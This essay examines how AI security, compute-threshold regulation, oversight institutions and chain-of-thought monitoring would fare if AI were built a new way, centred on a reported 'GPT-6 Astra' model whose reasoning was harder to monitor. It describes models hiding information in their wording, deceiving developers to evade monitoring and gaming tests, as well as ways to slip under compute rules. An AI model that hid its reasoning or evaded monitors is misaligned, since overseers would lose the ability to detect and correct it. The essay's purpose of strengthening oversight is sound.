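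Some of these measures would survive a change of paradigm better than others. Disconnecting a cable or ordering a halt works on any system. But OpenAI's August response, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also relies on expanded chain-of-thought monitoring and on alignment research, much of which would at least need to be adapted. OpenAI added these measures because isolation had proved insufficient. If they stopped working under a new paradigm, the company would again depend mainly on isolation, but with a system whose abilities it understood less well.

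### When there is no single file to guard

Guarding the weights file already protects only part of an AI system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* explains that developers now combine a language model with scaffolding. A model with external memory can in principle carry out any computation, which the weights alone can't do in a single pass.

A collective of models would go further in this direction, and the effect on security would depend on where its ability came from. If it needed all of twenty specialised models to work, the company could make theft harder by keeping them at separate sites. If its members were ordinary models that anyone could download, the valuable part would be the software that organised them, which might be small enough for an employee to email.

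Continual learning could spread valuable information over far more places if, for example, a million customers each had a copy that learned on the job. The company could still keep the shared weights in its own data centre and store what each copy had learned in a small separate file. That would preserve most of today's weight security, though the small files might contain customers' secrets.

If customers ran whole copies on their own machines instead, a thief would need only one and could pick the customer with the worst security. With 1,000 such sites, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is

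1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Attackers could also influence what such a system learned. This would give them much the same power as someone who ran an unauthorised fine-tuning job, without having to get inside the company. RAND's levels barely cover this danger because they are mainly about theft.

Offline training would be hard to combine with continual learning. OpenAI can cut a training run off from the internet because most of what the model learns comes before it has any customers. A system that learned from its work would be in training whenever customers used it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If a system never stopped learning, somebody would have to decide when to interrupt it for this documentation.

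### Guarding ideas instead of weights

The common view is hardest to defend if a new method needs far less computing power. A company's most valuable asset might then be a short idea, which many of the measures that protect a very large file would not protect.

In July 2026 RAND extended its five levels to what it calls algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the judgements of 20 experts and lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain such an insight. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. The experts thought attacks through people and through weaknesses in a company's procedures were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

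An important idea can be short. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an insight such as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The slow connections in Plan A's data centres would protect weights much better than ideas. At 1,000 bytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take about 32 years to copy out, but a 5,000-character description of a new method would take five seconds. OpenAI's 35-second halt has the same limitation, because a model that writes 100 tokens a second could write 3,500 in that time, which might be enough to explain such a method.

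Stealing weights gives a thief one working model immediately, while stealing an insight gives them no model but helps with every one they train later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary learning how to train models on human preferences before anyone had published the technique. The adversary could then have improved every language model it trained afterward.

At present, many thieves couldn't do much with such a secret, because they would also need computing power, data and skilled engineers. A shortage of any of these protects the laboratory to some extent. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of about 2.8 each year, or about 23 over three years. A new paradigm could bring an equally large drop all at once.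 The idea behind it would be easier to steal than a set of weights, and many more thieves would have enough computing power to use it.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means that each employee learns only what the job requires and few people know the complete idea. Suppose everyone who knows an idea has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 99% if 500 people know the idea (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) and about 5% if five do. Real leaks aren't independent, and a company can't build a frontier model with five people, but it can keep most of its staff from learning how all the parts fit together.

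That would change how a laboratory works much more than securing a file does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication for the top two levels. Some of these measures might need government help and take years to set up, so they advise companies that may want them to start planning now. They also note that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target. A cheap new method could make that the wrong choice, perhaps before the company had time to change it.

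Secrecy also has drawbacks for safety. Researchers who know only part of a design may be unable to judge the dangers of the whole, and the outside evaluators whom monika_j and Hobbhahn want to place inside companies would have the same problem. Secrecy conflicts more sharply with Plan A's transparency rule. Security specialists would want as few people as possible to know about a cheap way to train dangerous AI, but the plan would need inspectors from rival countries to know about it in order to ban it.

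Even perfect secrecy would give a company only a head start, which could last anywhere from weeks to years depending on how soon other researchers make the same discovery. A one-year head start would help a lot if the plan covers only three years. But once outsiders had found the method themselves, better security at the original laboratory couldn't stop them from using it.

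## Governance rules and institutional capacity

Once outsiders can build a dangerous system for themselves, only rules that bind every developer could stop them. Some clauses in such rules describe AI as it was when lawmakers wrote them, and these might not survive a change in how AI is built. The common view is that the rules would survive, because governments can regulate any technology, but that may depend more on the bodies that apply them. Those bodies consist of people with powers, budgets and contacts, who can learn about a new kind of system.

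### Rules based on training compute

Lawmakers mostly decide which AI models to regulate by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train them. Under the EU AI Act, developers have extra duties for models with "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

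California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* currently defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a similar New York law with the same threshold, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

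Compute has practical advantages as a test because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and outsiders can compare the developer's figure with the chips it has. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists.

Training a transformer takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

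6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which puts it just above California's line. If a new method gave the same abilities for a tenth of the compute, the figure would be 1.2 × 10²⁵. The model would be exactly as dangerous, but it would no longer be a frontier model in California or New York. It would still be just above the EU's line, until another improvement of the same size took it below that too.

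Falling below the training-compute threshold matters less in the EU than in California, because the EU uses the threshold only to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model below it is still covered if tests show those capabilities, and the Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. California makes the threshold part of its definition of a frontier model. A company that had trained larger models before would remain a "frontier developer", but most of its duties concern frontier models, and the new model wouldn't be one.

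Compute thresholds are becoming a less reliable guide to capability even without a new paradigm. At the pace of algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold in a little over two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can also distil a large model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model for typically less than 1% of its pretraining compute. New York's original law also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definition that Pozza and colleagues quote from the final version mentions only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

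Developers can also use less computation for training and more for inference, which means running the finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ in a design that reasons for longer, makes many attempts or combines several models. None of the existing threshold rules it compares puts any obligation on inference.

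Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months, because it reflects the technology of 2023. A fixed threshold thus becomes too strict for companies that keep training models in the old way and too lax for any company that finds a better method.

Other clauses rest on less obvious assumptions. California counts modifications that "the developer applies" to a model, which may not include what a copy learns from a customer. If a model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and a million copies each used another 10²⁰ to learn on the job, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁶, but each copy would be at only about half the 10²⁶ threshold. Similarly, a collective of twenty models that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations each would contain no frontier models, even though it used 4 × 10²⁶ in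 total. California also requires a report before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, but a system that changes every day has no obvious release date.

### Capability, size and incidents

Lawmakers could use other triggers, and some laws already combine several.

| Trigger | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations in California and New York | An equally capable model built more cheaply; a collective of smaller models |
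| Capability | High-impact capabilities in the EU | A system whose abilities testers failed to bring out |
| Size of the developer | Yearly revenue above $500 million in California and New York | A start-up or state laboratory with a cheap method |
| Incidents | "Critical safety incidents" in California | A dangerous system that has not yet done anything visible |

Of the possible triggers for regulation, a capability threshold is closest to what lawmakers care about, and its wording could stay the same if the architecture changed. But it works only as well as the tests behind it, and testers would have to relearn how to elicit capabilities from a new kind of system. It also takes effect late, perhaps after the developer has started using the model internally. The EU AI Act may still apply during that period, because Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that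 it may cover models even if their developers never release them. This matters for near-term plans because a company might keep its first automated researchers to itself.

A company's revenue doesn't depend on how it builds AI, so it couldn't escape a revenue threshold by changing its method. New York originally measured size by spending on compute, with limits of $5 million for one model and $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the state has replaced these limits with a revenue test. This would be an improvement if revenue were enough by itself, but in both New York and California the test applies only to developers that have also trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. A company could therefore still escape it by switching to a method that stays below that line. Requiring either condition instead of both would fix this,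 though it would create some paperwork for large companies with harmless models. It would still miss a laboratory that had billions in investment but no revenue and stayed below the compute line.

Incident rules mostly describe what an AI does. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, which defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This definition could apply to any AI. The other three require harm to have already happened, with two requiring death or injury and the third requiring catastrophic harm. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the law's sense.

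Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement covers only frontier models, though the state encourages developers to report incidents with other models. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among several changes that legislators made to address opposition. Legislators acknowledged in the law's preamble that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that California may then need more legislation.

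### Vague duties and powers to update

A sceptic could say that broad rules survive a change in how AI is built only by being vague. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That duty doesn't depend on the AI being a transformer, so it would also apply to a brain-like AI that counted as a frontier model. But the developer decides most of what the framework contains, so it could comply fully while relying on tests and monitors that no longer worked.

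The usual reply is that lawmakers can put a lasting duty in the statute and let an agency update the technical details. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the policy work that preceded California's law, warns that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete" and will probably need updating. In the EU, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds as needed to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, which is the power a regulator would need after a tenfold improvement.

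Regulators have so far been slow to update the compute threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change it, but Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so, and the July text still uses 10²⁵. One good reason for caution is that companies want to know which rules will apply before they spend heavily on a model.

California's legislators considered letting the Attorney General adjust the law's definitions by regulation but removed that power, according to the Assembly's analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 1 January 2027 and send recommendations to the Legislature. If a much cheaper method of building AI appeared in February 2027, the next review might not be due for eleven months. If an amendment then took as long to pass as the original law, almost nine months, the correction could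 take about 20 months, more than half the length of a three-year plan. New York might move faster, because its law gives rulemaking authority to a new state office.

The Commission can use its delegated powers to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators, which would be enough if someone found a cheaper way to train the same sort of model. It is much less clear that the Commission could use those powers to extend a law about models to a collective of AI systems, or to a million copies of a model that have learned different things. The EU would probably need new legislation to cover those.

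### Stopping AI development by tracking chips

Proposals to halt AI development depend on compute even more than today's laws do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) explains that compute is convenient to control because advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of chips are hard to hide, inspectors can count them, and only a few companies can make them. Barnett and Scher work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default.

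Barnett and Scher describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. In the one they favour, countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, and then use it for a Halt that could last decades. The table gives their risk ratings, along with the likely effect if compute stopped being the bottleneck.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in of a bad regime or values | If compute stopped being the bottleneck |
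|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Inspectors would lose their best way of finding violations |
| US National Project (the US government races to superintelligence) | High | Low | High | High | Rivals could catch up more easily |
| Light-Touch (private companies continue with few rules) | High | High | Medium | Medium | Few controls would be lost, but dangerous AI would spread faster |
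| Threat of Sabotage (countries deter each other by threatening to disrupt AI projects) | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Countries could no longer see what to sabotage |

The option Barnett and Scher consider safest would be weakened most by a new method that needs little compute, while the scenario with the fewest controls depends on compute the least. This is awkward for anyone who agrees with them, though other analysts might rate the scenarios differently.

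Proposed limits on training compute already vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify compute limits, and would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest, by Scher and others, would also regulate any cluster faster than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip.

These two limits support each other. An H100 does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them do about 2 × 10²³ in a year. A secret laboratory that stayed just below the monitored size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. With a method ten times more efficient, it could build an equally capable model in six months without breaking either limit.

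Developers may be able to get around the limits even with present methods by linking many small clusters over ordinary networks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that 101 clusters, each too small to be monitored, could match the training compute of GPT-4, and 625 could match that of Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024. With nearly 16 H100s per cluster, the larger network would contain about 10,000 chips, and inspectors who tracked factory sales might notice that many missing. If a new method needed only a hundredth of the compute, about 100 chips would be enough, and they would be far easier to hide.

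Barnett and Scher acknowledge that compute may not always be a useful point of control, and they ask what other controls exist. Governments could restrict research into more efficient algorithms, or require developers to train existing AIs not to help with it. They could also try to keep experts away from dangerous work. Barnett and Scher cite as a precedent the American effort to give former Soviet weapons scientists reasons not to work on nuclear technology. They say that very little research exists on such measures. All of these measures look harder to verify than a count of chips, since an inspector can't check whether a researcher has stopped thinking about a problem.

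A halt could also affect how soon researchers find a method that needs less compute. Researchers with little compute have a strong reason to look for efficient algorithms, so limits on chips might encourage discoveries that make those limits ineffective. But researchers may need large experiments to find such algorithms, and new ideas may get harder to find. Barnett and Scher raise these possibilities without settling them. The timing of a halt therefore matters a lot. Governments could at least try to slow the search if the halt began before anyone found such a method, but they might have to police consumer hardware if it began afterwards.

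Barnett and Scher note that monitoring inference may become more important if continual learning succeeds. They suggest that people might still use safe AI during a long halt, on chips designed only for inference. That would be much less reassuring if a system could learn a great deal while in use, for example by building up a large memory.

Governments are far from agreeing to any of this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports the proposal, but the United States opposes international regulation. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so a halt that left it out would achieve little.

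### What an institution keeps

A body that can investigate AI systems has several assets that don't depend on how those systems work:

- legal authority to demand information or access
- agreements under which companies share models before release
- technical staff who know how to design experiments and run them safely
- channels through which people can report incidents
- working relations with developers

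The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the best-documented example, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems, and leading companies give it access to models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says staff share the problems they find with the developers, who try to fix them and report back. The institute also shares findings with national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

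The institute lacks the first asset on the list. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute can't compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, and warns that its early access has been under threat. A company with a valuable new architecture might be especially reluctant to show it to outsiders.

The EU has the opposite weakness, with broad legal powers but few staff to use them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request access to advanced models, require developers to reduce risks, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible has only 36 people. The Commission says it will try technical discussions with developers before using these powers, but those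 discussions also require people who understand the systems.

Even strong legal authority may not reach a new kind of AI, because it extends only as far as the law's definitions. If a system fell outside them, the Commission would first have to argue that it was covered. The institute's working relations with OpenAI and Anthropic would probably survive a change of architecture at either company, but they would be of little use if the new paradigm came from a start-up that the institute had never dealt with.

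Other assets would quickly go out of date with a new kind of system, including much of UK AISI's skill at elicitation, because the institute primarily tests large language models. Human uplift studies should carry over more easily, because they measure how much better people do a task with an AI's help. Threat models, which describe how harm could come about, would need more thought. Testing a few large companies' models before release would miss the main danger if dangerous abilities no longer appeared there first.

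Expertise in one architecture would lose value too, although good researchers can learn another. UK AISI's staff already study more than chatbots; in October 2026 the institute published work on safeguards for open protein models. Specialists in a new paradigm could be hard to hire, since at first most of them would work for the company that invented it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector, so it has some chance of competing for these specialists.

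Replacing a set of tests is much easier than creating an institution. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute published its first general assessment of frontier AI about two years later. A government that started only after a change in how AI is built could spend most of a three-year plan reaching the same point. The UK institute could begin writing new tests within weeks if the new system's developer gave it access.

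## Noticing early that the paradigm has changed

An institution that can write new tests within weeks still has to notice that it needs them. The earlier it notices, the less time a new kind of system is in use without a working safeguard.

If re-fitting a safeguard takes *R* months, and planners learn of the change *N* months before the new system goes into use, the system runs without that safeguard for

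*R* − *N* months.

If re-fitting the safeguard takes six months and there is two months' notice (both figures are invented), the gap is four months. Each extra month of notice would shorten the gap by a month, but notice beyond six months would not help this safeguard. Delaying the system would also shorten the gap. Hobbhahn's imagined company accepts a delay of up to three months, and the full three months would leave a gap of one month.

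A system can do harm before its release, so *N* should be counted from the first serious use inside the company. If staff start using the system three months before release and planners hear about it two months before release, the planners are a month late. *N* is then −1, and the gap grows to seven months, almost a fifth of a three-year plan.

### How Astra's design became public

Outsiders got very little notice of the reported change in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's engineers knew the design when they trained the model. Before the release, according to the system card, OpenAI also used Astra internally under extra safeguards and studied how well its monitors worked on the model.

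On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim notes that the source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". Outsiders therefore learned of the design only because someone chose to talk to a journalist. In a blog post about the model that same day, OpenAI promised only "additional chain-of-thought monitoring", according to Gizmodo.

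Pachocki replied within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (2026) reports that he compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's and promised to share more about the design later.

Journalists gave different accounts of OpenAI's position. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the story. Kahn reported that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the use of looping, which implies they used it. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. Someone who followed the news closely still couldn't have said how much the architecture had changed.

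OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card that disclosed a substantial fall in monitorability. It would presumably have published this without the leak, so the leak gave outsiders two days' extra notice and a possible cause. The cause matters when planning for the next model. it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts* reports that Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, didn't know whether Astra would be much harder to monitor. He worried that OpenAI could use the same technique more heavily until monitoring failed completely. In the card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the design.

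Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already send the European AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the report covers the model's characteristics, the company's risk assessment and its safety measures, which can include making the chain of thought transparent. The report must also include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The European Commission treats the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to TNW.

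The AI Office may therefore have received useful evidence about Astra, but the public learned of the design from the press. Even a perfect report could have arrived on the day of release, giving officials no advance notice. If re-fitting took the hypothetical six months, the gap would have been just as long, and longer for OpenAI's internal use.

### Five indicators for readable reasoning

Regular disclosure could reduce this reliance on leaks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five indicators that frontier developers should report every quarter or with every new model. Each indicator corresponds to one of five conditions that, according to the paper, must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work.

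| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so | Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant details of the design, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read the reasoning | Naturalness | An average legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| The text reflects what the model actually computed | Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test, before and after post-training |
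| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful acts that get past the monitor |
| Reading the reasoning adds something to watching actions | Uplift | The monitor's results with actions only, reasoning only, and both |

If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed.

Checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful takes several tests, because the reasoning can mislead in different ways. The model may reach an answer first and then make up reasons for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words mean little. Or its exact wording may carry hidden information. Testers can check for hidden information by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and seeing whether the model then does worse. But a model that made up its reasons after reaching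 an answer could still pass this test.

Two experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) support measuring the conditions separately. In the first, a jury of three language models judged another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer, yet it gave exactly the right verdict only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In the second, a monitor could tell when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but so could a simple rule that looked only at the answers, so the experiment gave no evidence that the reasoning had helped the monitor.

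Davies and Bearman chose their indicators from 21 candidates found in research papers and company reports. Each candidate got a score from 1 to 5 on each of five questions: how informative it is, whether a method for measuring it exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how likely developers are to agree. Access to raw reasoning scored highest, with 22 out of 25. Details of the architecture scored 17, including only 2 for developers' likely agreement. Davies and Bearman included them anyway, because a model can keep writing out reasoning it no longer needs.

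They chose the best candidate for each condition instead of the five that scored highest overall, so that every condition would have an indicator. About ten researchers commented on the top choices. The scores are still rough, since nobody defined what a 2, 3 or 4 meant.

Davies and Bearman then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three companies fully reported uplift but only partly reported each of the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that no developer covers the full set, but that at least one has reported each indicator, which suggests that reporting the full set is feasible. The feasibility conclusion is somewhat generous, because uplift is the only indicator that any company has fully reported. The companies also define legibility and faithfulness differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

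Even uplift can be misleading as a single number. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful acts from actions alone and 90% when it can also read the reasoning. If better software raises the actions-only rate to 75%, uplift falls from 30 points to 15, although overseers still catch 90% with both. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report the results with and without the reasoning, as well as the uplift.

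### Signs for the other supporting properties

These indicators mainly cover reasoning in text, but planners could track the other supporting properties in a similar way.

For continual learning, Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for memories that people can't read and weights that change between sessions. Testers could also measure how much a system has learned since its release by giving it new tasks with and without its accumulated memory. If its success rate falls from 80% to 76% without the memory, the pre-release tests probably still describe most of what it can do. If it falls to 45%, nearly half of its performance depends on things those tests never covered. For a system whose weights change, testers would need to compare it with a saved copy of the original.

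If a model reached a given ability with much less compute than expected, it would show up as a break in the trend. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.8 a year, a model that matches last year's best should need about 36% as much. A developer that managed it with 3% would be about twelve times below the trend, which would be worth investigating even if the first explanation to consider were an error in the estimate. Some changes of this size are plausible. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. If a 90% saving applied to training a frontier model, it would equal a little over two years of ordinary algorithmic progress at once.

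Reinforcement learning can gradually displace pretraining as the source of a model's abilities. A developer could test for this by giving the pretrained model many attempts at tasks that the finished model can do. This would be more informative than reporting the fraction of training compute spent on reinforcement learning, which doesn't show what the model learned from it. If the pretrained model solves a task twice in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning probably made an existing ability more reliable. If it never succeeds, the ability may be new. A growing share of apparently new abilities would be a reason to doubt that the model's goals still belong to a character it learned from human text.

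The table separates leading signs, which planners can see before a change reaches the systems they guard, from confirming signs, which appear only afterwards.

| Property | Leading sign | Confirming sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | A new design allows many more steps before the model writes a token | Monitors that read the reasoning miss more harmful acts |
| Pretraining on human text | Developers plan much longer reinforcement learning, or start it earlier | Tests of character stop predicting conduct |
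| Weights fixed after release | Engineers build memories that people can't read, or plan to update weights between sessions | Abilities change between releases |
| Large central training runs | Small experiments match known results with far less compute | A laboratory with few chips matches the leading models |
| A single identifiable model | Developers train models to work in groups | A group does tasks that none of its members can do |

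Most of the five indicators confirm a change that has already happened. Davies and Bearman call detection a lagging indicator. They preferred direct measures of monitorability to measures of what damages it, because outsiders can verify direct measures more easily and developers are more willing to share them. Training pressure on the chain of thought, for example, scored 5 for informativeness but only 1 for outside verification, and 12 in total. This preference is sensible for choosing public disclosures, but it leaves out much of the information that would give early notice.

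Architecture is the main exception, provided developers disclose it early enough. If a training run takes nine months, an inspector who hears about a new design at the start has at least nine months' notice before the model is released, while one who first reads about it in the system card has none.

Outsiders may not need the whole design either. According to Davies and Bearman, Greenblatt and two colleagues proposed a week after Astra's release that developers report a model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without writing anything interpretable along the way. Engineers should be able to work out an upper limit before training begins, but they would need later tests to find out how well the model uses that depth.

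### False alarms and gradual change

Most new designs never reach a frontier model, so leading signs will produce false alarms. Suppose that 5% of quarters bring a change that breaks a particular safeguard. A warning sign appears in 80% of those quarters and in 10% of the others. The chance that a given warning is right is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 30%.

Seven warnings in ten would be false, but acting on them could still be worthwhile if the response takes little effort. A company might start re-fitting the safeguard after one warning and restrict the system only after two. If a second, independent sign were equally good, a change would be real about 77% of the time when both signs appeared. But both would appear in only 64% of the quarters with a real change, so a company that waited for both before doing anything would often act too late.

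Some experts thought the alarm about Astra was exaggerated. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the architecture as a rumour and questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning. He explains that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress a visible chain of thought, and that a larger ordinary model could also need fewer written steps. This is a good reason not to treat the name of a technique as a warning sign. But the people who raised the alarm had grounds for it, even if they may have been wrong about the cause, because OpenAI's own tests showed a fall in monitorability, which safeguards depend on.

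Gradual change causes the opposite problem, because no single step looks large enough to act on. Suppose a company investigates whenever the share of a model's harmful acts that monitoring catches is at least five percentage points lower than for the previous model. If that share goes from 95% to 91%, 87%, 83% and then 79%, the company never investigates, although the share missed has risen from 5% to 21%. With a fixed minimum of 85%, the fourth model would have failed. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 has the same advantage, because the reference stays fixed while each new model goes a little further than the last.

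### Secrecy and models kept inside companies

Companies normally publish system cards when they release a model, so a company that used its first automated researchers only internally might publish nothing about them, even though near-term plans are most concerned with those systems. Quarterly reports would help if they covered internal models. A change at a random time would then go unreported for a month and a half on average and three months at most. That delay is still a large part of the six months needed for re-fitting.

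Trade secrecy is harder to deal with, because early knowledge of a design is valuable to competitors as well as overseers. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic would generally share architectural details with outside evaluators if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such details could easily leak. Companies also have a motive to hide a model's chain of thought. Kahn points out that competitors can train their own models on it, so showing less of it makes the model harder to copy.

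Developers could reduce the conflict by disclosing a model's properties instead of the techniques behind them. An inspector could learn that the model's weights will change after release, or that its opaque depth will rise fivefold, without learning how. Even this would give competitors a hint if it became public, so developers might agree to tell only a few vetted people.

### Triggers agreed in advance

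Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will make it embarrassing for a company to let monitorability decline, but they acknowledge that it didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. OpenAI's results drew a lot of criticism, including from US Senator Chris Van Hollen. Astra is an imperfect test, because OpenAI published the results on the day of the release, too late for critics to change its mind. But the company knew beforehand what it would publish, and released the model despite the prospect of criticism. OpenAI argued that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

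A trigger agreed in advance leaves less room for such judgements when a company is about to launch a product. It needs a measurement, a limit, someone to take the measurement, and an action with a deadline. For example, if a monitor with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions catches fewer than 85% of harmful acts in an agreed set of tests, the trigger could require the company to keep the model out of unsupervised work until another method makes up the difference.

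OpenAI had a trigger like this for hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards even for internal use of a model at the "Critical" level. When OpenAI decided that Astra might reach that level, it tightened security and paused work that didn't comply. The Hugging Face incident had also given OpenAI a strong reason to act on hacking, so the written rule may not be the only reason it acted, but the rule did set out what staff had to do before the launch. OpenAI hasn't said where its limit is for monitorability. In the system card, it says only that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave it much less confident of detecting misbehaviour.

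An undefined red line is much easier to dispute. Kahn quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Nobody had specified how much extra depth would cross that line, so Pachocki could answer that the increase was small. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

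Two of the proposals that Davies and Bearman discuss would move in that direction. Greenblatt and colleagues want each developer to publish a policy listing the architectures that could reduce monitorability and the evidence that would rule this out. Rohin Shah, who is first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, proposes with a colleague that developers be required to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor. Under a rule like that, a developer who lacked the evidence couldn't go ahead with a new design.

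Triggers give developers more reason to game tests. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly so that developers can't train models to do well on them. But a limit means little if a developer can choose a test that its model passes. An outside body could choose the tests, keep some of them secret and replace them regularly. It could run the old and new versions on the same models to keep the limit consistent.

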